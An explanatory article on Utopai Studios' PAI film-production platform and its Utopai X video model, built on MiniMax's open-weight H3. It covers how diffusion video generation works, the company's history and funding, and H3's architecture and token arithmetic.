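# Utopai Studios' PAI production platform and the Utopai X video model

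## What Utopai launched, and how AI video generation works

Utopai Studios is a film and television company in Mountain View, California. It makes its own features and series with generative AI and builds the software it uses to make them. On 30 September 2026 it introduced PAI, software for running a professional production, and Utopai X, the video generation model inside PAI. Utopai X turns a written description or a set of pictures into video with sound.

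TV Tech's *Utopai Studios Launches New PAI and Utopai X to Advance Production Intelligence* (2026) describes PAI as a place to plan shots, develop assets (characters, props and other reusable designs), generate footage, review takes and manage revisions, with the screenplay and earlier creative decisions connected throughout. The article largely repeats the company's own account. Mo (2026), in *AI 视频榜全球第二，藏着一家新影视公司的野心*, an article for the Chinese technology site ifanr, describes the same division of work, in which the model generates video and PAI organises the script, characters, scenes, shots and feedback so that new footage can reuse earlier decisions. Utopai Studios' website expands the name as "Production Assistive Intelligence", though the launch material tends to use "production intelligence platform".

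The model got most of the attention because Utopai could cite its second place in a ranking where viewers compare clips without knowing who made them. Mo reports that Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the ranking, disclosed that Utopai built Utopai X by further training MiniMax H3, which the Shanghai company MiniMax had launched two months earlier. The Chinese AI news site 机器之心 ("Heart of the Machine") gives the same origin in *一家影视公司为什么能做出全球第二的视频模型* (2026), an article that is otherwise close to promotion.

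### From noise to a clip

Ten seconds of high-definition video at 24 frames a second is 240 pictures of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or about 1.5 billion numbers. Most of them are redundant, because a wall, for example, looks nearly the same from one frame to the next. Current video models therefore work on a compressed version. A network called a variational autoencoder (VAE) is trained to compress frames into a much smaller block of numbers, called the *latent representation* or latent, and to turn that block back into frames. If the VAE shrinks height and width eightfold and time fourfold, and stores 16 values at each remaining point, the 1.5 billion numbers become about 31 million, a 48-fold reduction. These ratios are illustrative and may not match H3's. Decompression is imperfect, which is one reason small lettering and distant faces tend to come out poorly.

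To generate a video, the program fills a latent block of the right size with random numbers, and a second, much larger network removes this noise step by step. At each step, the network takes in the current block and a number indicating how far the process has progressed. It also takes in the user's text and often some reference images, which an encoder has turned into numbers. The network outputs a direction in which to change every value in the block, and the program makes a small change in that direction and runs the network again. Many systems run the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference so that the video follows the prompt more closely. When the noise is gone, the VAE decodes the block into frames.

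The large network is usually a diffusion transformer, or DiT. It cuts the latent into patches and calculates how strongly each patch should influence every other one, including patches from earlier and later moments. Because the whole clip takes shape together, a face can stay the same from the first second to the last. Comparing every pair of patches is also a large part of why clips are short, since doubling the length doubles the patches and quadruples the pairs. A 90-minute film is 540 times as long as a ten-second clip, so a single pass over it would involve about 290,000 times as many pairs. Engineers have shortcuts that reduce the computation, but not enough that anyone generates a feature film in one pass. H3 has the same general structure. vLLM's *MiniMax H3*, a guide to running the model, lists diffusion transformers, a shared encoder and VAEs among the files to download.

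*Flow matching* is a widely used way to train the noise-removing network. Training takes a real clip and compresses it into a latent, z. It draws a block of random noise of the same size, ε, picks a number t between 0 and 1 at random, and mixes the two:

xₜ = (1 − t) ε + t z

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise and at t = 1 it is the real clip. In between, it moves along a straight line whose direction is z − ε. The network has to estimate that direction from the mixture, and training adjusts it to reduce the average squared error:

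L(θ) = E ‖ v(xₜ, t, c; θ) − (z − ε) ‖²

Here v is the network's output, a proposed direction of change for every number in the latent. θ is the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and c is the guidance that belongs to the clip, such as its caption. The bars with the superscript 2 mean the sum of the squared errors over all the numbers in the latent, and E means the average over many clips and captions, draws of noise and values of t. Training aims to reduce the loss, L. To make a new clip, the program starts with fresh noise at t = 0 and adds v/N to the latent at each of N steps. This is the general method, and particular models may vary it.

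The formula shows why film-makers have trouble keeping people and costumes the same from shot to shot. When t is near zero, the mixture holds almost no information about the clip, so the best available estimate points towards an average of everything that fits the caption. As the noise clears, details that the caption leaves open are settled in a way that depends on the noise the program started with. Two runs of "a woman in a grey wool coat" will give two different coats and very probably two different women. The loss also scores one clip at a time, with no term that compares it with the other shots in a scene, so anything the rest of the film requires has to come in through c.

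### Base models, post-training and open weights

A *base model* is a general model that others adapt by further training. Making one takes a huge number of clips and a lot of computing, and the resulting model can handle many kinds of task. According to MiniMax's model card, H3 gained its broad ability to handle text, images, video and audio during pre-training, before any specialisation.

*Post-training* adjusts those finished parameters further. The simplest version keeps the same loss but changes the data, so that the network trains on, say, a few thousand well-lit dramatic shots. In another version, people choose between pairs of outputs, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) shifts the parameters towards the kind of clip they preferred. A third teaches the network to reach a clean result in fewer steps, which makes it faster. For example, on 11 November 2026 MiniMax released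 H3-Image, a still-image model derived from H3. 钛媒体's *MiniMax开源H3-Image图像模型* lists new data, reinforcement learning and step reduction among the changes, and reports that the model makes a picture of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels in under ten seconds.

机器之心 compares a base model to a generalist without professional training, and Utopai's work on H3 to a targeted course in film. The comparison is fair up to a point, but it gives the post-training too much credit. H3 could already generate moving water, walking people and matching sound, which take a lot of training to learn. Post-training can change a model's behavior considerably, and viewers may notice the change at once, but it still builds on what the base model can do. Mo's article calls Utopai X both "self-developed" and post-trained from H3, but "self-developed" accurately describes only the post-training.

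Utopai could do this because H3 has *open weights*. Weights are most of a model's parameters, and open weights are ones that the developer lets other people download. A studio that downloads them can use its own machines to train the model on its own footage, then build a product around the result. Customers of a closed model send prompts to the developer's servers and get clips back, and they can change the parameters only if the developer sells that as a service. 财经网's *MiniMax H3正式开源，华为昇腾、AMD、HuggingFace、ComfyUI等芯片厂商、开发社区Day 0适配* (2026) dates H3's release to 3 August 2026.

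An "open" model's licence can still restrict who uses the weights and for what, and the release may leave parts out. People have to request access before they can download H3. MiniMax also kept back the module that produces H3's highest resolution and another that turns prompts and reference material into a structured form for the model, according to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking*.

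### Why a feature is harder than a clip

H3 makes clips of four to 15 seconds, so a 90-minute feature needs at least 360 of them. Seedance 2.5, a rival model from the Chinese company ByteDance, makes 30-second clips, which would halve the minimum to 180.

Longer clips help less than this arithmetic suggests because a film is made up of separate shots, each running from one cut to the next. Both Mo and 机器之心 put a feature at hundreds or even thousands of shots. At a thousand, the average shot lasts 5.4 seconds, well within the length H3 can already generate. The ability to extend a clip past its end is of limited help for the same reason. Campaign India's *Utopai Studios unveils PAI 2.0 for AI filmmaking* reported that Utopai's previous version, PAI 2.0, advertised "virtually unlimited extension". Extension is useful for a long take, but when the film cuts to the other side of the room, the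 new shot has to show the same actor, wallpaper and lamp from an angle that no earlier frame contains.

机器之心 reports that general video models let characters gain and lose weight, rooms warp, and the light change direction as the camera moves. The article is favorable to Utopai and has reason to stress other tools' faults, but a hands-on comparison with no connection to Utopai found similar problems within single clips. 虎嗅网's *实测MiniMax H3与Seedance 2.5视频模型* (2026) gave both models the same script, in which a fox runs into a natural history museum at midnight and touches noses with a waking tyrannosaur skeleton, all in one unbroken 15-second take with several elaborate camera moves. H3 kept the museum's layout consistent but skipped most of the shot instructions, while Seedance carried out the camera moves but made the space incoherent. Both models failed a task that called for robot training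 footage from several camera positions, perhaps the closest of the tests to ordinary film coverage. The models shared only three tasks and were tested through different interfaces with different output settings, so the results are weak evidence of which is better. They do suggest that in the summer of 2026 there was still a trade-off between following detailed direction and keeping a space consistent, even within a single shot.

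Revisions then have to preserve what the director has already approved. In two ordinary cases Mo gives, a director approves a character's design but wants different lighting, or likes the layout of a set but wants the actor to do something else in it. Utopai Studios says that revising a shot without losing continuity is one of the problems that guide PAI's development.

In an invented example, a detective named Ines wears a grey wool coat through the middle of a film, and the director has approved thirty shots that show it. When the editor assembles them, Ines is hard to see against a grey harbour. The director now wants the coat dark green and everything else unchanged.

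The crude method is to change the word in the prompt and generate each shot again. Each new clip starts from different noise, so Ines now turns her head half a second late and the crane behind her has moved. Reusing the original noise helps, but the guidance c enters at every step, including the first, so a changed word can still alter more than the coat. A better method, which may well be enough for one shot, is to give the model the approved clip as a reference and ask for an edit. H3 accepts video as a reference, and The Decoder reported that H3 led Artificial Analysis's ranking for video editing when its weights came out.

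But there are thirty shots to edit. "Dark green" covers many shades, so every edit needs the same picture of the new coat. If each edit then has a 95 per cent chance of passing the director's inspection, independently of the others, the chance that all thirty pass is about 21 per cent (0.95 to the thirtieth power), and on average one or two will need redoing. If a better model raised the chance to 99 per cent per shot, all thirty would pass about 74 per cent of the time.

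Improving the model will not help find the thirty shots, however. In one, Ines is out of the room and the coat hangs over a chair, and in another it appears only as a reflection in a tram window. She tears the sleeve halfway through the sequence, so the tear belongs in every shot set after that point in the story and in none set before it, and the editor has moved one scene into a flashback. For the eighth shot, the director chose the fourth take, which is not the newest file. A witness says "the woman in grey" in a scene where the coat never appears, and that line now needs a new recording.

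A clip generator has none of this information. It takes a prompt and some references and returns a clip, and its parameters don't change. On a conventional set, a script supervisor tracks these details in notes and photographs. A film-maker with a bare video model has to track them by hand, then translate the relevant ones into a prompt thirty times. 机器之心 complains that isolated tools in general have no access to what earlier shots contain, which assets the director has approved, or which step of the production comes next.

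Ines's director needs a record of the film, kept outside the video model, that supplies the relevant parts for each shot. This record, called the *production context*, contains the screenplay, characters, locations, assets, approved choices and revisions that a new shot must agree with. Utopai uses PAI to keep this record. By Mo's account, a film-maker starting a new shot in PAI can call up the settled designs instead of describing the story world again.

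## From 3D worlds to a film studio and PAI 2.0, 2022 to August 2026

Cecilia Shen and Jie Yang founded Utopai in 2022 as Cybever, which made 3D software for building virtual landscapes and towns. Shen became chief executive and Yang chief technology officer. They had met at X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects. According to Forbes' *Meet The 25-Year-Old Vying To Become Hollywood’s First AI Movie Mogul* (2026), Shen grew up in Toronto, dropped out of the University of Waterloo during the pandemic and worked on AI at the Royal Bank of Canada before joining X. Yang was head of research at X and her manager's manager, according to GamesBeat's *Cybever unveils AI-based 3D world creation platform*.

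The early software relied on *procedural generation*, in which a program builds a place from rules. A designer might draw a road, then have the program put houses within twenty metres of it and trees on any slope too steep for houses. The program uses random numbers to vary the details, and if the designer moves the road, the houses move too.

Cybever opened a trial version in September 2024. It turned a sketch into terrain and a layout, then added ready-made objects from marketplaces such as TurboSquid and Daz 3D. Yang argued that tools which generate each object directly from text are limited in quality and scale, so Cybever started with objects that human artists had already made. Cybever said the tools worked with the game engine Unreal Engine 5. By December, Geo Week News (2024) described a version that used language models to turn text into a broad environment, which creators then filled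 with their own assets or other artists'. The company told GamesBeat that business had grown 400 per cent in a month, but didn't give the amounts. They must have been small, since Forbes puts the company's 2024 revenue at $750,000.

*Constructing a 3D Town from a Single Image* (2025), a paper by researchers at UC Santa Cruz, Columbia University and Cybever, automated more of the work. Its system, 3DTown, needs no new training and starts from one picture of a town seen from above. It cuts the picture into overlapping regions and runs an existing 3D object generator on each, which gives more detail than treating the town as one object. It then joins the regions using a technique related to flow matching that generates only the missing parts.

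Utopai Studios' *Why 3D Layout Is the Missing Link in AI Video Generation*, a post from the Cybever period, reports that 72 per cent of human raters preferred 3DTown's reconstructions to those of competing methods. OpenAI's GPT-4o, used as a judge, preferred their texture and structure 92 per cent of the time. The company concluded that 3D layout gives AI video the control and consistency it lacks. But these comparisons used 3D scenes, so they are evidence that 3DTown reconstructs towns well and provide little evidence about video.

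### Fixing the layout before making the picture

There was a sound idea behind the leap from towns to video. Film-makers often plan a difficult scene with *previsualisation*, or previz, a rough animated version that shows where the actors stand and how the camera moves. If the previz is a 3D scene, everything in it has a position in metres. The virtual camera has a position, a direction and a focal length. Suppose a point is X metres to the right of the camera's line of sight, Y metres above it and Z metres in front of the camera. Two divisions give its place on the screen:

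u = f X / Z  and  v = f Y / Z

Here u and v are distances from the centre of the picture in pixels, and f is the focal length, also in pixels. Ines, the detective from the earlier example, now stands five metres in front of the camera, with a lamp two metres behind her and one metre to the right. If f is 1,500 and she is 1.7 metres tall, she takes up 510 pixels of the picture's height and the lamp appears 214 pixels to the right of centre.

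The film then cuts to a second camera, twelve metres away and facing the first. The lamp is five metres from this camera and appears 300 pixels to the left of centre, while Ines has shrunk to 364 pixels. Both views come from the same stored positions, so they agree even if forty other shots separate them, which a text prompt can't guarantee.

For every frame, the program can also produce a depth map, a picture in which each pixel records the distance to the nearest surface. The video model receives these maps as part of its guidance, c. Far fewer clips fit both a caption and a depth map than fit the caption alone, so the model can move towards the right layout from its earliest steps. The map contains no colour, so it helps place Ines correctly but doesn't specify the shade of grey of her coat.

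The 3D scene can be very crude. *CoaG* (2026) uses only a ground plane and one cylinder per person to set people's positions, their movements and the camera's path, while text and a reference image determine the look. Fine detail is harder. *VideoFrom3D* (2025) reports that video models guided by rough geometry do poorly on complex scenes because they have to get picture quality, motion and consistency right at once. Its system first uses an image model to make a few detailed, consistent views, then a video model to fill in the frames between them. NVIDIA publishes a guide to a similar workflow in Blender, a free 3D program, in which the camera angle, depth and subject position carry over into the generated video.

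Cybever wanted to automate filmmaking from script to video. *The Future of AI-Powered Filmmaking*, another Utopai Studios post from before the change of name, describes software that splits a script into scenes, draws storyboards, builds each location with a tool called 3D-EnGen and turns the result into video. According to the post, a user could move a prop or change the light without regenerating the sequence. That is easy inside the 3D scene, but a model still has to redraw at least the video frames that show the prop. The post does not name the video model or explain what keeps the rest of the picture unchanged.

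In *About the Studio* on its website, Utopai Studios calls its 2025 version the industry's first previz-to-video pipeline. *CinePreGen* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) had already used exact scene data from a game engine to guide a diffusion model under a moving camera, so Utopai was not the first to think of the method. It may have been early in offering it for finished footage, because *CinePreGen* was a research system for planning shots, while Utopai was promising cinema-quality pictures.

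### Why a tool company became a studio

In August 2025 Cybever renamed itself Utopai Studios and announced that it would make films and series. Utopai Studios (2025) explained that the name combines the idea of a utopia for storytellers with "AI".

Shen's reasons were largely commercial. She had said earlier that year that companies that only supply tools to Hollywood become part of the crew and miss "the real value", according to *Cybever Rebrands As Utopai Studios With $110 Million In Revenue*. She told Forbes that selling a tool "isn't sexy at all" and that a technology provider could not become a $10 billion company. The tool business was growing when she decided this. Forbes estimates revenue of $7.5 million for the first half of 2025, ten times the total for the previous year. A successful film could be worth far more to its owner than a software licence, but the owner also bears the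 loss if the film fails.

Shen also argues on creative grounds in *Can AI Make a Movie?* that a model asked for a cinematic scene returns an average of the scenes in its training data, and that nobody has decided where the camera should be. The first claim is mathematically loose, since each run produces one particular clip. The second is stronger, because a director has reasons to care about many of the details that a prompt leaves open.

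Marco Weber, an independent producer, became the new studio's co-chief executive, and the production designer Kirk Petruccelli became its chief creative officer (Barraclough, *Utopai Studios Launches With Historical Epic ‘Cortés’ and Sci-Fi Series Project ‘Space’*). Weber controlled the rights to the studio's first two projects. When he left in January 2026 to found Ex Machina Studios, he took one of them, the series *Space Nation*, with him, though Utopai stayed on as co-producer.

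Utopai's most prominent researcher is Zijian He, its chief scientific officer. Bolies's *Utopai Studios Launches PAI 2.0 Generative Video Platform* and a company release from April 2026 list him as a founder, but Forbes names only Shen and Yang. 封面新闻's *25岁掌舵10亿美元估值AI影视独角兽 沈思琪* (2026) describes He as a former senior research scientist at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta set up that laboratory only in mid-2025, so he probably joined Utopai long after 2022. Utopai says it also employs veterans of Google Research, Amazon's AGI group and Adobe Firefly, and has more than 80 staff in total.

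### PAI in public, March to July 2026

Utopai opened PAI to the public on 5 March 2026. In *Utopai Studios opens access to PAI long-form AI video model*, Shabanov (2026) presents it as a replacement for the separate tools that longer stories had required. PAI could produce a sequence up to one minute long, with up to 16 shots, at up to 4K resolution. Users could then use ordinary language to request changes to a single frame or the whole video, and the session kept the earlier context.

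Utopai said that characters and places stayed stable across the sequence, and that PAI blocked requests for copyrighted characters and the likenesses of public figures. Professional users worry about both issues, but Shabanov's article reports the company's account without testing either claim. It also doesn't state the model's size, what it was trained on, or whether the model generated 4K pictures directly or enlarged smaller ones.

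An update on 15 April raised the maximum length to three minutes and improved the Story Agent, the part of PAI meant to keep shots, scenes and edits consistent with one another. Multi-turn editing let a film-maker revise a sequence through a series of instructions. Utopai Studios also promised more varied voices, better character likeness and asset management, and suggested using PAI to repair or relight footage after a shoot. The update used a "next-generation model", but the company gave no further details about it and did not explain how the Story Agent worked or how often edits made unintended changes.

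The same release called three-minute 4K video an "industry-first" but did not compare PAI with any other product. Kling, a Chinese video service, had already let users extend clips to about three minutes since 2024, and in late 2025 Google's Veo 3.1 could reach nearly two and a half minutes by repeated extension. Both features launched at resolutions well below 4K, so Utopai may have been the first to sell three-minute video in 4K.

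Even if it was, the record would not mean much, because software can enlarge a smaller picture to 4K and any editor can join clips into a three-minute sequence. Keeping characters and settings consistent for three minutes is much harder, and Utopai published no measurement of that.

Researchers were also publishing work on this problem at the time. *InfinityStory* (March 2026) notes that earlier systems in which several AI agents plan a story still produced clips of only 4 to 16 seconds, and that the scenery drifted when the clips were joined. It adds components to keep backgrounds stable and move characters from one shot to the next. In *Camera Artist* (April 2026), one agent oversees the story, a second plans the shots in sequence and adds camera and framing directions, and a third generates the shots and stitches them together. These papers show that planning with agents and joining the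 results was a known approach when Utopai announced its update, though they describe research systems and so don't refute a claim about commercial products.

PAI 2.0 came out at the start of June and covered the process around the clips. He wanted it to create a "Claude Code moment" for media, a reference to Anthropic's programming agent, which plans and carries out a coding task from a description of the goal. TV Technology's *Utopai Studios Launches Pai 2.0, Cinematic Storytelling AI System* describes an agent that works out what the user wants to make and directs them to a suitable workflow. Easy Mode goes step by step from story and references through storyboard and clips to a finished timeline. Pro Mode opens Canvas, a workspace where users can branch, compare and edit all of these in any order.

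PAI 2.0 generated a two-by-two set of keyframes, still pictures that fix particular moments, for each 15-second segment. A three-minute video would then have 12 segments and 48 keyframes. The "virtually limitless" extension that Utopai advertised probably meant adding segments and using the keyframes and stored references to keep them consistent. Keyframes also let a user catch a wrong costume or layout before the system generated any movement, which takes far more computing than a still.

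The new version came with monthly and annual subscriptions, extra credits and custom plans for companies. Utopai shut PAI 1.0 down on 2 July and matched customers' unused credits one for one. Bolies reports that the company was aiming the product at marketing agencies and creators who make their own video, a broader market than film studios.

The best-known demonstration was a short film of about three minutes by the director PJ Ace, an invented history of American independence in which George Washington carries a Gatling gun and wears flag-patterned shorts. PJ Ace told 封面新闻 that PAI 2.0 extracted characters and places from the script, locked them as "persistent identities" and planned the storyboard before generating any pictures. He said the characters and places stayed consistent across dozens of shots. The film is a better test than a single clip because it has many cuts. But it is only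 one film, and its director is experienced and did not say how many takes he discarded. A less practised user could have had a very different experience.

Reports disagree about when PAI first came out. TV Technology dates its debut to April, less than two months before PAI 2.0, while Bolies and Forbes give March and Shabanov gives 5 March. TV Technology may have counted from the 15 April update, which came 48 days before the company fixed customers' credit balances for the move to PAI 2.0.

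### Revenue, investors and Korea

Forbes and the June coverage all give PAI's annual recurring revenue as $11 million. Utopai gave Forbes this figure for PAI's first 60 days and was still using it in June. Annual recurring revenue usually projects current subscription or contract income over a year, so the figure means about $917,000 a month, not that Utopai had collected $11 million. Forbes attributes the revenue to licences with several production companies around the world, and there is no public breakdown by customer.

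One large customer, the listed Chinese film and television company Huace, agreed in April 2026 to use PAI as its main engine for long-form work. The agreement includes a usage-based revenue share and what Utopai Studios called a "massive annual usage commitment". Neither company disclosed the agreement's value or length. Huace's founder, Zhao Yifang, said the company had looked closely at the available models and chosen PAI for its long-form abilities and its coverage of the whole production process. This endorsement carries some weight because Huace makes television at scale, but it appeared in a joint press release that also called PAI "artificial general intelligence". Nothing about PAI suggests that it fits the usual meaning of that term, a system that can do most intellectual work as well as a person.

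PAI also attracted two basketball stars. James Harden made an animated short about his beard with Utopai in April, which The Ankler called "rough" but said might still reach an audience. Carmelo Anthony invested through his company, Creative 7 Productions, and became a partner in developing sports stories. Earlier backers included Tom Ryan, a former president of Paramount+, and Roland Emmerich, the director of *Independence Day*.

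The $1 billion valuation comes from the round Anthony invested in. Both sides declined to say how much he invested. Forbes estimates about $5 million, which would buy half a per cent of the company at that valuation. The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off* also calls Utopai a "unicorn", a private start-up worth at least $1 billion. Mo later described the valuation as a Forbes estimate, but Forbes states it as fact and estimates only how much Anthony invested.

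This kind of valuation multiplies the price of the latest shares by the total number of shares, so a small investment can produce a very high valuation. Utopai's $1 billion valuation was about 90 times PAI's recurring revenue. Forbes called it astronomical for a company that had yet to release a full-length film or series, and put the company's 2025 revenue at under $50 million. The often-repeated figure of $110 million refers to expected income from the first two productions, mostly still to be earned, although K-entertechhub's *Silicon Valley AI Buys the Heart of K-Drama* (2026) reported it as annual revenue.

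Utopai grew partly by buying an ordinary production company. In November 2025 Utopai set up Utopai East as a 50-50 venture with Stock Farm Road, an investment firm co-founded by Brian Koo, a grandson of LG's founder. On 2 February 2026 Utopai East announced, without giving a price, that it had bought all of Alquimista Media, a Seoul company with 15 scripted series and films in development. The deal brought in experienced Korean producers, led by Alquimista's founder, Hyun Park, a former head of the global division at the television producer Studio Dragon. The 15 projects began as conventional productions, so they are little evidence of what PAI could do.

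In August 2026 Utopai merged the venture into the main company and made Park president for the Asia-Pacific region. By then the company had about 25 projects in development or production, more than 18 of them from that region, according to Ramachandran's *Utopai Studios Unifies Asia-Pacific Operations, Taps Hyun Park to Lead Region*. The report does not mention what Stock Farm Road received for its half. Utopai's April release on Huace had already called Utopai East a "wholly owned subsidiary", so ownership may have changed months before the reorganisation.

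### The model before H3

Utopai has not disclosed which model generated PAI's video before MiniMax released H3. The first three versions of PAI came out before H3, so none can have launched with it. On its website, the company describes a "Cinematic Foundation Model" from 2025 that it says grew out of the 3D work and could reason across several shots, but it does not give the model's size, architecture or training data.

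He told 封面新闻 in July that PAI 2.0 ran on a proprietary model that Utopai had trained itself. This may mean that Utopai built a base model from scratch, which would have been a major expense for a company of its size, or equally that it post-trained someone else's model, as it later did with H3. The platform may have used several models, since TV Technology's description of PAI 2.0 refers to image and video generation "models". The 15-second segments don't show whether the base model was Utopai's own, because several commercial models of the period had the same limit.

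It is also unclear how much of Cybever's 3D method remains in PAI. Forbes describes PAI as a procedural content generation engine in which users design a character model once and choose camera angles, which sounds like the old 3D software. Shabanov describes it as a video model with a workflow around it. Both could be right if PAI builds a 3D scene behind the interface, but Utopai has not said that it does.

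The missing details matter most for the company's promises about copyright. In February, Utopai said all its models and datasets were "fully licensed and contractually approved", K-entertechhub reported. In April, it said it did not train on copyrighted materials at all. The promises differ because film footage that needs a license is normally under copyright. If Utopai did start from another developer's base model, either promise would also have to cover that developer's training data.

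## MiniMax H3, the model beneath Utopai X, July and August 2026

MiniMax has disclosed far more about H3 than Utopai has about any model of its own, so H3's documentation is the best guide to the technology underneath Utopai X. MiniMax launched H3 as a paid service on 31 July 2026, promised to publish the weights within days, and did so on 3 August. Baptista, who covered the launch for Reuters, counts MiniMax among China's "AI tigers", a group of well-funded start-ups founded to compete with the big technology companies. MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

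MiniMax aimed H3 mainly at advertising, online shopping, product design and games. The launch post groups the model's uses under four headings, and only one, opening titles, is about film. That left plenty of room for a studio to specialise the model in drama.

H3's predecessors, Hailuo 01 and 02, came from a period when developers built separate models for text-to-video, editing, copying a motion and other tasks. MiniMax trained H3 as one network on all of these from the start, along with still images and sound. Language connects the tasks, since each training example has a written description of the target clip and of how any reference material relates to it. To write the descriptions, MiniMax built a pipeline that typically processed about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and condensed them to about 4,000. H3 therefore learned from very long descriptions,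 so a one-line prompt is quite unlike its training data.

### From instructions to a 2K clip

The first of H3's three stages, H3-Context-IR ("IR" stands for "intermediate representation"), deals with this mismatch. It identifies how the user's text, pictures, video and sound relate, then produces a structured description for the video model.

MiniMax's model card includes its output for a ten-second scene on a starship's bridge. The description splits the scene into two shots with a cut at 4.5 seconds. It specifies the camera moves and the captain's age, hair and uniform, then covers sound effects and music in separate paragraphs.

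A second example is closer to a film revision. The source clip shows a man in a pink suit holding a lamb, and the user wants him to speak. Context-IR specifies that the man's identity, his clothes, the lamb, the framing and the light must stay the same. It marks the background music for partial reuse and takes only the voice from another recording. Ines's director needs this kind of instruction for the green coat, though the video model may still change more than the description specifies.

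Context-IR can also fill in details that the user left out, which is convenient for a single advertisement. In a film, it has to make the same choice in the next scene, and it can do that only if someone gives it the earlier choice.

H3-Base, the second stage, generates the video and sound. The picture is 768 pixels on its shorter side (1,344 by 768 for widescreen). H3-Regenerate-2K then puts this clip and the original instructions through the base model again to produce a version with a shorter side of 1,440 pixels. An ordinary enlarging program works only from the small picture, so it has to infer the letters on a blurred shop sign. Regeneration can also use the sign's wording or a photograph of it from the original instructions. The reasoning is sound, but MiniMax's launch post and model card give no measurements comparing the two methods.

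MiniMax published only the middle stage and the components it needs:

| Part | Job | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H3-Context-IR | Writes the structured description | On MiniMax's servers only, with public guides for people who want to build their own |
| H3-Base | Generates video and sound at 768p | Weights public, in two versions |
| Text encoder and VAEs | Convert text, pictures and sound to and from numbers | Weights public |
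| H3-Regenerate-2K | Produces the larger picture | On MiniMax's servers only, with a promise of later release |
| Sparse attention | Saves computation by skipping less important pairs of patches | Withheld, with a promise of later release |

MiniMax explains that Context-IR depends on several hosted models and services, and that the 2K module was too complex to release at once. It also warns in its self-hosting guide, *Run and self-host MiniMax H3* (2026), that H3-Base alone does not reproduce the full service.

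### Inside H3-Base

Of the two published versions, FL2VA works from text alone or from text plus a first frame, a last frame or both. Ref2VA works from reference material and accepts up to nine images, three video clips and three sound clips, but no more than 12 files in total. Each video or sound clip must last between two and 15 seconds, and the clips of each type can total no more than 15 seconds. Sound can't be the only reference.

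Both versions make clips of four to 15 seconds at 24 frames a second, with stereo sound sampled 32,000 times a second (film sound normally uses 48,000). MiniMax says H3 generates dialogue reliably in 11 languages. Twelve files are plenty for an advertisement, but a conversation between three characters could use most of them on faces, costumes, voices and the room, so a film-maker has to choose what each shot needs.

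H3 reads text with Qwen3-VL-32B, an existing language model that also processes pictures. It uses the numbers from Qwen's 50th layer, which already encode much of the text's meaning, rather than text generated by Qwen. *Video DeltaNet* (Xi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the size as 5,120 numbers per text token. Reference pictures go through both Qwen, which captures what they show, and the visual VAE, which preserves how they look. Sound goes only through an audio VAE.

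All of this, along with the noisy video and sound that H3 will clean up, forms one long sequence that passes through a transformer with 33 billion parameters. MiniMax's diagram shows 50 repeated blocks, but vLLM's *MiniMax H3* guide gives 52, perhaps because it includes two small blocks that prepare the text. In each block, an attention layer lets every token draw on every other token, then a feed-forward layer processes each token separately.

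H3 is a *single-stream* transformer, so text, picture and sound tokens share these layers. When a door slams, the tokens for the sound and for the moving door can influence each other at every step, so the two have a good chance of coinciding. A separate sound model would have to add the slam by working from the finished video.

About 13 billion of the 33 billion parameters are used for adaptive layer normalisation, or AdaLN. They scale and shift the numbers inside each block according to how much noise remains, with different settings for different kinds of token. These adjustments don't depend on what the clip shows, so if the sequence of noise levels is fixed, a program can calculate them once, store the results and leave the 13 billion parameters out of memory. This probably explains why Shi and Shi (2026), in *Running a 20B Video Diffusion Transformer on Consumer Hardware*, counted only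 20.4 billion parameters in the copy they ran.

H3 also varies the basic noise-removal recipe, in which every step covers an equal share of the way from noise to clip. Let σ = 1 − t be the share of noise in the mixture. A standard formula with a setting s, called the shift, replaces each evenly spaced σ with

σ′ = sσ / (1 + (s − 1)σ)

H3 normally uses a shift of 12 for video and 3 for sound. Halfway through the run, at σ = 0.5, the video is still 92 per cent noise and the sound 75 per cent. With 49 steps, the video stays above 97 per cent noise for the first 14, more than a quarter of the run. According to *Sol-H3* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), this stage settles the overall layout and movement. Fine detail comes in the later steps.

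MiniMax used *distillation* to train the published versions of H3 to follow the prompt closely with one run of the network per step instead of two. This halves the computation but may make further training harder.

### A 15-second clip in numbers

A 15-second clip of 1,344 by 768 pixels at 24 frames a second has 360 frames. H3's visual VAE nominally compresses time by a factor of four and width and height by a factor of 16 each, and stores 24 values at each remaining position. The clip should then become 90 latent frames of 84 by 48 positions.

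The real number of latent frames is higher. H3 accepts only frame counts of the form 17k + 5, where k is a whole number, so the nearest it can get to 15 seconds is 362 frames, or 15.08 seconds. The VAE handles these in separate groups of 17 and turns each group into five latent frames, apparently because the first frame gets its own latent frame and the other 16 share four. The five remaining frames become two latent frames. With 21 full groups, the total is 21 × 5 + 2 = 107. The same arithmetic gives 102 latent frames for a 345-frame clip, which is what Xi and colleagues measured.

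The transformer groups the latent positions within each latent frame into two-by-two patches and treats each patch as a token, so a latent frame has 42 × 24 = 1,008 tokens. The audio VAE produces 40 tokens a second for each of the two stereo channels.

| | Nominal 15 seconds | Clip H3 actually makes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | 360 | 362 |
| Latent frames | 90 | 107 |
| Numbers in the video latent | 8.7 million | 10.4 million |
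| Video tokens | 90,720 | 107,856 |
| Sound tokens, both channels | 1,200 | about 1,207 |

The original frames hold about 1.1 billion numbers, so the compression is roughly 108-fold. Video tokens outnumber sound tokens by about 89 to one, so generating the soundtrack along with the picture adds little computation. Each block compares about 11.6 billion pairs of video tokens at every step. Xi and colleagues found that attention took more than 85 per cent of the transformer's running time.

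Each video token uses 96 numbers to represent a square of 32 by 32 pixels over as many as four frames. *Decoding Without a Decoder* (2026) points out that this is up to 12,288 colour values. The face of an extra at the back of a crowd may fit inside a single token, and the VAE has to reconstruct the eyes and mouth from those 96 numbers. Training the transformer further on good footage can only partly help. A larger picture helps more, because the same face then covers several tokens.

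But a larger picture takes much more computation. At 2,560 by 1,440, each latent frame would have 3,600 tokens and the clip about 385,000. Attention would have to compare almost 13 times as many pairs, and the small version of the clip that regeneration also takes in would add more.

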